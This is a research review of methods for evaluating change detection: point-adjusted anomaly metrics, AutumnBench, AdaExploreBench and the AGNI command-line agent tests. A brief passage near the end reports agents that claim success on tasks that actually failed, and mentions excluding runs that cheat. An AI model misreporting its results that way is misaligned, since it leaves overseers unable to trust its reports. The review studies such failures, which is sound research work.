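The random program now scores higher than the real detector because its two lucky hits count as 100, while its 18 false alarms still count as 18. It will hit the stretch at least once in 87% of recordings, and a longer stretch makes a hit more likely.

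*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) showed that this happens with real data. On recordings from a water treatment test plant, random scores had a plain F1 of 0.216 and an adjusted F1 of 0.969. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports a similar result on the WADI dataset. Random scores reached 0.961 there by flagging only 0.17% of steps, and beat the best detector in the study on this measure.

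The rule would be even more lenient if the environment changed permanently. If the change came at step 166 of a 500-step LunarLander episode, a program that flagged 1% of steps at random would average fewer than two false alarms before it. The program would have a 97% chance of raising at least one alarm afterwards, and whenever it did, its adjusted F1 would be above 0.99. The SAIL-ON trials also accepted any alarm after the change, but they failed an agent for a single false alarm before it.

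### What researchers use instead

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version, PA%K, which applies the adjustment only if the detector flagged at least K% of the stretch. With K at 20, the adjustment still applies to the real detector in the example but not to the random program.

Point adjustment is still in use. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports the adjusted F1 alongside the plain F1 and a summary of PA%K over all values of K. In *CRAFTIIF* (2026), adjustment raises one detector's F1 on satellite data from 0.295 to 0.898. *PaAno* (2026) drops point adjustment, while *LEAP* (2026) includes the adjusted figure only for comparison and bases no claims on it.

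All but the first two of these papers use TSB-AD, a large collection of cleaned-up datasets. According to *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), it has 530 series for evaluation and 68 separate ones for choosing settings. TSB-AD still includes the adjusted F1 among its nine measures, but mainly uses VUS-PR to rank detectors. VUS-PR gives partial credit for alarms within a certain distance of an anomaly, and averages precision and recall over all thresholds and a range of distances.

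Partial credit can inflate the results of random anomaly scores. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, found that random scores averaged a VUS-PR of 0.03 with no tolerance and 0.16 when the tolerance extended to 128 steps. Their version of the measure chooses the tolerance for each anomaly by how much the detector gains over random scores, which lowers the 0.16 to 0.04. When an agent's environment changes at a known step, tolerance before that step makes no sense, because any earlier alarm is false.

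*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) independently tested the measures that replaced point adjustment by checking how often random scores came within 10% of the best of six real detectors. A single random run did so on at most 11% of the UCR archive's series under any of these measures. Lyu then reported only the best of 41 random runs, as a researcher might do after trying many random seeds. Random scores then came within 10% on 60% of series under AUROC, but on only 8% under VUS-PR.

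Each series has only one anomalous stretch, so a meaningless score that happens to be high during that stretch will get a high AUROC. An OOD-RL-Bench episode also has one changed stretch, so a high AUROC in a single episode is weak evidence that the score detects the change. Averaging over 20 episodes makes a high AUROC by chance much less likely.

No single measure covers everything an operator might want. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (Wagner, Nair and colleagues, 2025) sets out nine requirements, including that a measure should give better scores for earlier alarms, fewer false alarms and fewer repeated alarms for the same fault. None of the 37 measures the paper examines meets all nine. It introduces two new ones that do, but both assume that anomalies are rare and temporary.

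The same assumption limits how much of this work can be reused in tests for agents. Precision-based measures give random guesses low scores because anomalies are rare. In the UCR archive, anomalies typically make up 0.34% of a series, so a program that raises alarms at random is almost always wrong and its precision stays near zero. In a LunarLander episode, 67% of the steps come after the change, so the same program would have a precision of about 0.67 without detecting anything.

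## AutumnBench: people and language models asked to find a changed rule

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares people and language models by behaviour alone, because neither gives every step the anomaly score that AUROC requires. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with three tasks in each. The player works out a hidden part of a picture in the first task, brings the grid to a target state in the second, and finds the moment when a rule changes in the third, called change detection. The researchers recruited 517 people online and tested three language models. The 2026 conference version, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, covers five models.

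### Explore first, then find the change

Each world is a grid of coloured cells, usually 16 by 16. At every step the player presses an arrow key, clicks a cell or does nothing. Examples include growing plants, sandcastles and the strategy game Nim, and 19 of the worlds involve chance. Players see only the colours, so some variables stay hidden.

The player first explores freely, with no goal, reward or time limit, and can reset the world to its starting state at any time. The player already knows that one rule will change in the test, but not which rule or when.

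The test starts when the player chooses to move on. The world behaves normally until some condition triggers the changed rule. A player who notices the change presses a button to report it, then looks back through the frames of the test and submits the one in which the change occurred.

The correct answer, t\*, is the first step at which the observations so far would have been impossible in the original world, given the player's actions. This first observable moment is also the onset, because Warrier and colleagues require the changed rule to take effect at that step.

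### A treasure hunt with a faulty key

Warrier and colleagues illustrate their programming language with a treasure hunt on a five-by-five grid. A grey cell, the probe, starts at the left edge of the second row and moves with the arrow keys. A blue bar along the top shows how close the nearest treasure is, with a random error of up to one unit. Clicking on a hidden treasure turns it gold.

As an invented example, suppose that in the changed version the left key does nothing while the probe is in the rightmost column. A player presses right four times and then left. Under the original rules the probe would move back one column, but it stays where it is, so t\* is 5. If the player had first moved down three rows, t\* would have been 8.

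Another player presses right twice, then left, and spends the next 200 steps clicking on cells looking for treasure. The probe never reaches the last column. The original rules could have produced everything on the screen, so there is no correct frame to submit yet.

Because t\* requires an observation that was impossible under the original rules, AutumnBench leaves out changes that only affect how often something happens. If the blue bar started to read one unit too high nine times out of ten, instead of one time in three, every reading would still be possible and t\* would never arrive. The same is true of a lock that jams more often than before. With the changes that remain, a player who knows the original rules can always detect the change from a single observation.

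### How the answer is scored

If the player submits frame t, the score is

- 0 if t is earlier than t\* − 1
- 1 if t is t\* − 1 or t\*
- 1.377 / (1 − r e^(−r)) − 1.178 if t is later than t\*, where r = t / t\*

In the treasure hunt with t\* = 5, frame 3 scores zero, frames 4 and 5 score full marks, frame 6 scores 0.98 and frame 10 scores 0.71.

The penalty for lateness depends on the ratio of t to t\*, so an answer five frames late loses 0.29 when t\* is 5 but only about 0.001 when t\* is 100. The formula uses the frame the player submits, not the moment the player pressed the button, so a player who watches for another 50 steps and then goes back to the right frame still gets full marks. The score therefore measures how well the player locates the change, not the detection delay reported for other detectors.

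The score never falls below about 0.2, however late the answer is. This matters because changes are often easy to trigger by accident. Warrier and colleagues ran an agent that acts at random, and on average it triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time. If that agent always submitted its last frame, without looking at the grid, it would score at least 16% (0.8 × 0.2).

### Results

The table gives average scores over the 43 worlds, with change detection separate from the other two tasks.

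| Model | Change detection | Hidden picture | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

People did far better than the models. Their published change detection score was above 90% in most worlds but 15% in one. Three of the six models scored below the blind strategy of wandering for 1,000 steps and submitting the last frame, and the other three scored only a few points above that strategy's minimum score.

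Any frame after the change earns about 0.2, so averages this low mean that many runs scored zero. At least 60% of Qwen's runs must have done so. Five perfect answers and 38 zeros would give Gemini 2.5 Pro's average of 11.6%.

A player can score zero by naming a frame that is too early, which is a false alarm, or by never triggering the change, which is a failure to explore. The score is the same in both cases, but a record of whether the changed rule took effect during each test would show which one occurred.

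Results from two worlds suggest that exploration was part of the models' difficulty. The random agent never triggered the change in either world. People scored 97% in one and 74% in the other, while Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored zero in both.

Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model in the comparison, did much better than Claude 4 Sonnet on the other two tasks and scored twice as high on change detection, but still no higher than o3. The order of the top three probably means little, because each world counts for 2.3 percentage points, and with 43 worlds the margin of error on a score near 20% is about 12 points either way. These results date from early 2026, and more capable models have appeared since, so the table can't show how large the gap is today.

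Warrier and colleagues also checked whether AutumnBench scores correlate with scores on other benchmarks. Across the six models, the overall score had a rank correlation of 0.89 with SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the change detection score had a correlation of only 0.26. They suggest that change detection requires reasoning about how the world would have behaved under the old rules, a skill that existing benchmarks don't test directly. They may be right, but with only six models and such uncertain scores, a weak correlation could easily arise by chance.

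### How people and models explored

Each world's program contains conditional rules, such as "if the player clicks on a treasure, reveal it". Warrier and colleagues counted how many of these rules took effect at least once during exploration. They also scored how similar the player's actions just before each reset were to those just after it, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same sequence).

| Player | Rules triggered while exploring | Similarity of actions before and after a reset |
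|---|---|---|
| People | 92.5% | 0.64 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82.5% | 0.35 |
| o3 | 78.4% | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.3% | 0.33 |

A player can't notice that a rule has changed if it never saw the rule take effect. Every model tended to score higher over all three tasks in worlds where it had triggered more of the rules, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. Some of this correlation may arise because simpler worlds are easier to explore fully and to answer questions about.

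People also reset more often than the models. Warrier and colleagues think people use resets as experiments, repeating almost the same actions with one variation to isolate its effect. The similarity scores are consistent with this, but the human interface inserts a "do nothing" action whenever the player doesn't act in time, and the researchers counted "do nothing" like any other action. If the data included the automatic ones, two stretches in which a person mostly watched the screen would look very similar even if the person wasn't experimenting. The models had to choose every "do nothing" themselves. o3 had the best change detection score, even though its actions before and after a reset had the least in common.

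The paper's figures contradict the claim that people clicked on more distinct cells than every model in every world. In one world, people clicked on an average of one cell, and every model clicked on more. But in some worlds people clicked on far more cells than the models did. In one, people clicked on about 76 cells and no model clicked on more than 24.

Claude 4 Sonnet's notes from another world show how poor exploration can lead to a misunderstanding of the rules. The world contained a single blue cell that apparently wanders by itself. Claude pressed right, saw the cell move left, and concluded that the arrow keys worked in reverse. It kept testing keys and clicks, and revised its theory several times. It also tried an action called "step" to see whether anything moved by itself, saw no effect, and noted that nothing did. But "step" is for paging through recorded frames in the test,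 and Claude's notes record no use of "do nothing" during exploration. Claude discovered only in the test that the cell moves when the player does nothing. The task here was to work out a hidden picture, but in change detection the same misunderstanding would probably have caused a false alarm as soon as the cell moved in a direction Claude didn't expect.

The models may also have stopped too soon. Claude 4 Sonnet's input averaged 13,271 tokens by the last turn of the test, including the full history. Even at one token per cell, that holds only about 50 frames of a 16-by-16 grid, covering both exploration and test. The random agent needed 295 steps on average to trigger a change. A purposeful player needs fewer, but 50 frames leave little room to learn the rules and then recheck each one. However, after allowing for each world's difficulty, Warrier and colleagues found no relation between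 run length and score for o3 and only a weak one for Qwen. More computation helped with change detection in only 14 of the 43 worlds.

### A composite person against a single run

A person and a language model can be compared by their behaviour alone, without examining how either represents the world, but this doesn't by itself make the comparison fair.

The published human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of the scores of the 20 people who attempted it. Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile because they believed that many of the low scores reflected a lack of effort. If five people score 100% on a problem and 15 score zero, the average is 25%, but the published score is 100%. In the original evaluation, each model attempted each problem once.

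Suppose a model found the change perfectly in 20% of its attempts at every world. It would score about 20% with one attempt per world, but about 40% if scored at the 80th percentile of 20 attempts per world. That is still far below the human figures, so people's lead is probably real, but it is smaller than the published gap.

The interfaces also differ, and some of the differences favour the models. People watched coloured squares move at three to eight frames per second and had to react in real time. The models received each grid as a list of colour names, could take as long as they liked over each step, and could keep written notes. However, a person sees at a glance that a shape has moved, while a model has to compare two lists of 256 words. A low score could therefore mean that the model misread the grid rather than failed to learn the rules.

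A model's score also depends on its instructions. The researchers asked the models to explore "efficiently and effectively", which could encourage a model to stop early. They told the models that only the most recent states were visible, although each request contained the full history. People got an interactive tutorial for their task and had to pass comprehension checks. They made 20 attempts at each of the 129 problems, an average of five problems per person, so most had some practice with the controls.

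### Being told to look for a change

Before they start to explore, all players know that a rule will change. This helps them in two ways.

Every AutumnBench test contains a change, which makes surprises easier to interpret. Suppose a player misunderstands its world in 5% of episodes and sees something that contradicts its expectations although no rule has changed. If only one episode in 1,000 contains a real change, and the change always shows, about 2% of the contradictions come from real changes, so an agent would be right to doubt its own understanding first. In AutumnBench, if players always trigger the change, about 95% of the contradictions come from it.

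The announcement also affects what players do. They have no other work in the test, so they can retest each rule they have learned. An agent with a job to do would come across the faulty left key only if its work took it to the last column.

AutumnBench therefore can't show how often a player would notice a change that nobody had mentioned, which is the situation that AdaExploreBench, another test of language models, sets up. It also can't give a false alarm rate for unchanged worlds, because every test includes a change and the player only has to decide when it happened. The models' low scores are more striking because they had been told what to look for and had nothing else to do.

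## AdaExploreBench: language models facing unannounced rule changes

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a series of decisions to make in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing, whereas AutumnBench asks them to look for a change. A hidden rule determines which decisions score well, and it changes partway through. The researchers don't announce the change, but they tell the agent in the prompt that the rule "may or may not change" and that a sharp fall in scores could be a sign of it.

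### One episode

Each of the 256 episodes has 96 cases in 12 batches of eight. In one episode, the agent supervises factory production. For each work order it chooses one of four actions, from mildest to strongest: keep the current sequence, resequence the work on the same line, authorise overtime, or move the work elsewhere. Each order comes with eight numbers, but only three affect which action works best. At the start, stronger actions work better when many labour hours remain, the line's throughput is falling, and a machine will take long to recover.

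Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 cases, called probes, and see what each of the four actions would earn on them. Probes don't reduce its score. The agent then receives the eight real cases, chooses its actions and learns only what those actions earned, between about −0.33 and 0.98 per case.

After batch 7, the rule no longer depends on the machine's recovery time but on the forecast of how long machines will be unavailable. Rising throughput, which used to favour milder action, now favours stronger action. Every rule change in the benchmark replaces one relevant factor and reverses the effect of another.

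OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had described the old rule correctly. Two cases in its next set of probes differed only in throughput. With the higher throughput, the payoff for overtime rose from −0.08 to 0.12 and that for resequencing fell from 0.67 to 0.51. Higher throughput now shifted the payoffs toward the stronger action, the reverse of the old rule. Yet in the next batch GPT-6 Sol chose the strongest action for an order on a line with sharply falling throughput. It lost 0.33, while resequencing would have earned 0.50. At the end of the episode it named the new factor correctly but still described rising throughput as a reason for milder action.

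### Why past cases disappear

After each batch, Wang and colleagues delete the real cases and the agent's choices from its history, but keep the payoffs and the agent's own probes with their results. If the past cases stayed, every batch would give the agent eight more pieces of evidence about the rule, even if it hadn't looked for any. Without them, the agent can study the rule in detail only through its own probes.

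Repeating an old probe is the surest way to detect a change. Payoffs involve no chance, so if the same case has a different payoff the second time, the rule has changed. The rule can change only between batches, so an agent that repeated a few well-chosen probes before each batch could detect the change before making any decisions under the new rule. Throughput trend runs from −16 to 16, and at zero it adds nothing to the payoff before or after this episode's reversal, so repeating a probe with a trend of zero can't reveal the reversal.

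The agent can also notice that it is earning less, and the drop is clearer the better it knew the old rule. The change alters the best action in about half of the cases. Suppose an agent has been choosing the best action 90% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other actions. If it keeps acting the same way, its average falls from 7.2 correct choices per batch to 3.7, which is easy to notice. An agent that was right 40% of the time falls from 3.2 to 2.4, which is well within the ordinary variation between batches.

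### What the models recognised

Wang and colleagues ask the agent which factors matter, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end of the episode. They delete each question and answer from the agent's history so that they don't influence its later behaviour. They count the true change as three items: a factor removed, a factor added and an effect reversed. Change Recognition is the F1 score for the items implied by the agent's two answers. In the factory episode, GPT-6 Sol found two of the three items and reported no false ones, for a score of 0.80.

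Calibrated accuracy scores the decisions themselves. Choosing at random scores zero and always making the best choice scores 100%, with partial credit for choices that are nearly as good.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Probes per episode | Old probes repeated after the change | Old rule's factors exactly right | Change Recognition | Same description before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
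| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 88 | 10.3 | 44% | 63.7% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62% | 99 | 7.0 | 38% | 47.6% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53% | 113 | 16.0 | 46% | 44.5% | 29% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 42 | 5.5 | 29% | 25.9% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 23 | 0.7 | 21% | 10.0% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 21% | 13 | 0.1 | 11% | 10.3% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 8 | 1.0 | 0% | 13.8% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 5 | 0.2 | 0% | 6.3% | 33% |

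Across all models, when the agent described the rule both before and after the change, the two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of episodes. The table doesn't include OpenAI's strongest model. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes GPT-6 Sol as a mid-priced model, less capable than the flagship GPT-6 Astra.

Among the six models that had been doing clearly better than chance, the calibrated accuracy of decisions fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, each model was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level.

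Removing the change raised calibrated accuracy over the whole episode by an average of 6.2 points. About half of each episode comes before the change, so the gain is roughly 12 points on the cases the change could affect. Leaving past cases visible raised accuracy by an average of 9.4 points. Both averages cover six models. With Qwen3.5-9B, which also completed these runs, they are 5.3 and 10.3. Gemini wasn't part of either comparison.

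The visible cases improved decisions but not Change Recognition, which averaged 22.6% over the seven models without them and 20.7% with them. Old cases can also mislead. Qwen3.8-27B made fewer than half as many probes when it could see past cases and almost stopped repeating old ones, and its accuracy fell by 3.9 points. Run and Ding identify a central difficulty for agents that adapt through their history as working out which evidence still applies after a change, when the history mixes evidence from the old and new rules.

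Repeating more old probes didn't reliably help either. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash repeated more of them than Gemini but recognised less of the change. For several models, though, Change Recognition was higher in episodes where the agent repeated more probes, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.32 for Gemini. This may be because an agent that already suspects a change has a reason to repeat its probes.

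Wang and colleagues also required agents to probe before every batch. Across seven models, the average number of probes per episode rose from 43 to 63, and Change Recognition rose from 22.6% to 26.1%. More than half of the gain in Change Recognition came from Qwen3.8-27B. Calibrated accuracy fell by 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that agents choose uninformative probes, but didn't measure probe quality directly.

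### Learning a rule and noticing that it changed

A low Change Recognition score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent failed to notice the change, because the score depends just as much on the agent's earlier description of the old rule. Even the best model at this, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, named exactly the right factors for the old rule in only 46% of episodes. An agent that named all eight fields every time without exploring would get an F1 of 54.5% for identifying factors, and three of the eight models scored lower.

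Suppose an agent in the factory overlooks throughput at first, then learns the new rule perfectly. Throughput appears in its descriptions as an added factor instead of a reversed one, so its Change Recognition is 0.67. An agent that knew nothing about the old rule and then learned the new one perfectly would score 0.33. An agent that realises at once that something has changed, but can't work out the new rule and repeats its old description, scores zero.

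The measure can also credit an agent that didn't notice the change. An agent might decide that it had misjudged the rule from the start and correct its description. If both descriptions were right when it gave them, it gets full marks.

The scoring also makes reversals harder to recover than replacements, because an agent gets credit for a reversal only if it describes the same factor correctly before and after the change. Across all models, agents recovered 33.5% of replacements but only 10.8% of reversals. Wang and colleagues infer that agents struggle to revise what they believe about a familiar factor. The scoring probably explains only part of the difference. If we treat Gemini's 73.6% on replacements as its chance of describing a factor correctly once, its chance of doing so twice would be about 54%, but it recovered only 27.7% of reversals.

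One remedy is to delay the change until the agent has shown that it knows the old rule. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) does this with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player must work out whether to match cards by colour, shape or number. The rule changes only after five correct matches in a row. When the cards were described in text, the best models matched or exceeded the 11 human participants. This is compatible with the AdaExploreBench results, because a player who notices the change has only two or three other rules to try. The score counts the guesses needed to complete each rule, so it still combines noticing the change with finding the new rule.

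*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent with a separate component for each of the two abilities. The agent works out which objects activate a machine, and the rule changes without notice after a set number of successes. One component guides the agent's reasoning through a fixed set of stages. The other uses a second language model to detect when a consistently successful rule stops working. Alderete and colleagues attribute 94% of the gain in accuracy to the guided reasoning, while the monitor mainly kept the agent from committing to the outdated rule.

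### False alarms and the time of detection

AdaExploreBench has no false alarm rate. Wang and colleagues ran unchanged versions of the episodes, but they asked for a description only at the end, so there is no earlier description to compare it with. This gap matters most for the weaker models. Llama 3.1 8B changed its description in two-thirds of the episodes but had a Change Recognition of only 6.3%, so most of its revisions had little to do with the actual change. It might have revised its description just as often if the rule had stayed the same. Also asking for a description halfway through the unchanged episodes would test this.

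Change Recognition also does not measure when an agent notices the change. The final description comes 40 to 56 cases after the change, so an agent that noticed immediately can get the same score as one that noticed in the last batch.

The number of probes an agent makes can hint at whether it noticed a change, but Change Recognition doesn't take this number into account. GPT-6 Sol made 99 probes in the average changed episode and 57 in the average unchanged one. About seven of the extra probes were repeats that the researchers counted as new because the rule had changed. The other 35 suggest that GPT-6 Sol often noticed something wrong and investigated. Excluding such repeats, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made 12 extra probes and GPT-6 Luna only one. Comparing the number of probes batch by batch could also show when each agent began to react.

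*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) builds this kind of comparison into the test. The agent has several groups of interchangeable tools, and the group that works reliably changes without warning. At the later change points, the run splits into branches with the same history, and in one branch nothing changes. GPT-5.5 completed 98% of its turns in an unchanged branch and 87% when the reliable group switched to one that had never been reliable. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 94% to 66%. The branches isolate the effect of the change, but they don't show whether the agent noticed it. GPT-5.5 often called several groups in the same turn, and an agent can complete the task that way without knowing which group is reliable.

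### A grid puzzle that measures only success

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) also puts language models in shifting conditions, but it doesn't measure whether they notice the changes. The agent has to collect three keys and leave a small grid through a door, seeing only the 25 cells around it. Every 25 steps, conditions can shift so that movement becomes less reliable or uses more energy. The prompt warns that the environment can shift, and the event log the agent receives can include the entry "ENV SHIFT". Run and Ding argue that announced and hidden changes test different abilities, so success on this task wouldn't show that an agent could detect a change for itself.

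On the largest grid, four of the five models escaped in 26% to 38% of episodes, and the fifth never did. Some successes on the smallest grid may not have involved a shift, since GPT-5 mini's successful episodes there lasted an average of 23 steps and the first shift came at step 25. Disruption sometimes helped. In a separate test with only five episodes per setting, GPT-5.2 won almost every time when the game teleported it every ten steps, but did worse at some longer intervals. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that some teleports give the agent free exploration, which would raise its success rate whether or not it understood what had happened.

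## Command-line agents: seeing a change, recognising it and acting on it

Many language-model agents work through the command line, typing commands and reading the output. Benchmarks usually score them by whether the finished work passes automatic checks, which reveals little about what an agent noticed while working. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) kept that score but also traced how far each agent got in dealing with a change.

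The AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) pipeline starts from a task that an agent has already solved and breaks an assumption behind the solution. Suppose the agent has to save a file in a directory called /workspace. Its solution depends on being able to write there, which the instructions don't guarantee. AGNI makes the directory read-only without changing the instructions or the checks. The agent can still succeed, for example by restoring write access first.

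The change is in place when the run starts, so there is no detection delay to measure. The agent also hasn't worked in the unchanged version of the task. Its expectations come from training, so the nominal environment is the ordinary computer that the model has learned about.

### Checking that the change matters

AGNI uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at every stage. The model attempts each original task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt passes. GPT-5.5 then lists the assumptions behind the solutions and proposes ways to break them. A change can affect what the agent finds, which tools it has, what it may do or how commands behave. To stay in the dataset, each change has to meet four conditions:

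- The original reference solution fails in the changed environment.
- A rewritten reference solution passes there.
- At least one of eight new attempts by GPT-5.5 passes, without any hint about the change.
- Every successful attempt shows the agent dealing with the change, and no attempt cheats.

These conditions exclude changes that make no difference or make the task impossible. However, another model might solve the task without encountering the change, like the Angry Birds players whose shots never moved the altered block. Singh and colleagues therefore searched the commands of all seven models they tested. Depending on the model and the test set, 90.7% to 99.0% of runs touched the changed component, and at most 2.7% of successful runs avoided it.

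An agent can use a changed component without seeing evidence of the change. In one task, the agent has to count the log-file lines that contain words such as "ERROR". AGNI stores the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search runs normally but finds nothing. The only clue is a suspicious row of zeros. An agent can also stop before the evidence appears. In another task, GPT-5.5 built an application and confirmed that the file existed, but never ran it. The change caused an error that appeared only when the grader launched the program.

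The conditions may also affect the ranking of the models. AGNI keeps only changes that GPT-5.5 can handle at least occasionally, so it discards any that only another model could have handled. But the changes target assumptions in GPT-5.5's solutions, which could put it at a disadvantage. The published results don't show which effect is larger.

### How much success the agents lost

Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first test set, which has 140 pairs of original and changed tasks. It fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the other two sets. Singh and colleagues chose the pairs to cover low, medium and high difficulty, so a different mix would have given a different drop. The table covers the first set, with five runs per task.

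| Model | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks | Changed runs that repeated a failed approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 15% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 28% |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 28% |

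A small drop in success rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model adapts well, because a model with a low success rate can't fall far. On the third test set, Mistral Large 3 fell by 14.3 percentage points and Kimi 2.6 by 12.4, but Mistral lost two-thirds of its successes (from 21.1% to 6.9%), while Kimi lost about a sixth.

The models also ran with different amounts of reasoning. GPT-5.5 used a high setting, while Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Flash ran without extended reasoning. The setting can matter a lot, as GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 41.5% of the changed tasks at its low setting and 61.9% at its high one. But the amount of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5.5 on the changed tasks.

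### Telling the agent what changed

Singh and colleagues also ran the changed tasks with a short note that described the change but not how to get round it. For the read-only directory, such a note would state that /workspace rejects writes. They measured the share of the lost success that the note restored:

recovered share = (success with the note − success without it) / (success on the original task − success without the note)

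The seven models averaged 71.7%, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1%. The agents could therefore do much of the work once they knew about the change. The rest of the loss came from tasks that were harder even when the agents knew about it.

Agents did not necessarily fail to notice the change in 71.7% of the lost runs, because the note gives them the diagnosis as well as the warning, before they have made a plan or used any of their 32 turns. It would also help an agent that had seen the suspicious zeros but couldn't explain them. A vaguer note, saying only that something about the computer was unusual, would help separate noticing from diagnosing. Adding the same vague note to unchanged tasks would show whether a warning simply makes agents more careful.

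### Equal recognition, unequal success

To find out where runs went wrong, Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label each step. A run reaches "observed" when the output contains evidence of the change, and "recognised" when the agent treats that evidence as unexpected. It reaches "diagnosed" when the agent identifies the changed condition well enough to respond to it, and "revised" when the agent's new approach gets past the obstacle.

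| Share of runs on changed tasks | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Touched the changed component | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
| Passed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognised changes equally often, although GPT-5.5 would seem to notice them about twice as often if judged by task success alone. The difference in success arose after recognition. Even when Grok had diagnosed the change and got past it, it passed only 64% of the time. It also failed 28% of the original tasks, so many of those later failures may have had nothing to do with the change.

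Based on the same figures, the two models seem to need different improvements. If we treat each row as a subset of the one above, about 19% of GPT-5.5's runs failed to recognise the change, and only another 6% failed after recognising it. For Grok, the shares were 20% and about 45%. Singh and colleagues emphasise that agents see evidence but don't turn it into a diagnosis and a new strategy. That fits Grok, but most of GPT-5.5's failures apparently came before recognition.

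Two GPT-5.5 runs both count as failures, but they failed for different reasons. In one, the agent didn't start its application, so it saw no evidence of the change. In the other, which had the re-encoded logs, it found the zeros suspicious but repeated the same kind of search and reported that the words were absent. An agent can also succeed without noticing a change. In one task, AGNI adds a stray character to a script's first line so that the script can't start directly, but an agent that always passes scripts to the command interpreter bash would avoid the problem.

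Reaching the "revised" stage also depends on more than willingness to act. An agent that recognises a problem and tries three new approaches doesn't reach that stage if they all fail. An agent also doesn't reach it if it finds /workspace read-only, suspects that an administrator locked it on purpose and stops to ask, though that might be the best response in a real workplace.

### One model as builder, solver and judge

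GPT-5.5 generates the changes, its own attempts determine which are kept, and it then judges every model's runs, including its own. When it judges a run, it is given a description of the change and whether the run passed. Its instructions forbid it to infer earlier stages from the result, but this information could still affect how it interprets an ambiguous remark. Such a bias would tend to favour GPT-5.5, which passed more often. It would not easily explain the equal recognition rates, but it could have widened the gap in diagnosis.

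The judge can also credit only what an agent writes or does, so a model that explains itself at length gives the judge more chances to find signs that it recognised the change than one that changes its command without comment. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that using language models to build and evaluate the tests may introduce biases that their checks don't remove.

Other studies give mixed evidence on how reliable such judges are. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the main judge agreed with human labels on 76% of a 160-case sample. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that claim success when the task has failed. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, the best judge had an AUROC of only 0.54 at spotting these failures. AGNI avoids this weakness by giving the judge the true result, but hindsight can then influence the labels.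 A second judge from another company, without access to the result, would show how much the labels depend on that information.

### Recognition when nothing has changed

AGNI doesn't report a false alarm rate. Singh and colleagues ran the original tasks but reported recognition only for the changed ones, so we can't tell how often an agent suspects a change that isn't there. The definition of recognition guards against some false alarms, because it excludes general unease that doesn't concern evidence of the actual change. But the judge is given a description of the change and might mistake an unrelated remark for recognition. A simple way to test this would be to give the judge runs on unchanged tasks, together with the description of a change, and count how often it reports recognition.

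In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents flagged 91.3% of the tool calls that failed with an explicit error and 58.8% of those that silently returned a wrong but believable value. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked. If agents raised false alarms at the same rate when there was a fault, they really detected only about 44% of the silent errors. AGNI's recognition rates might need a smaller correction or none, but only runs in which the environment doesn't change can show which.

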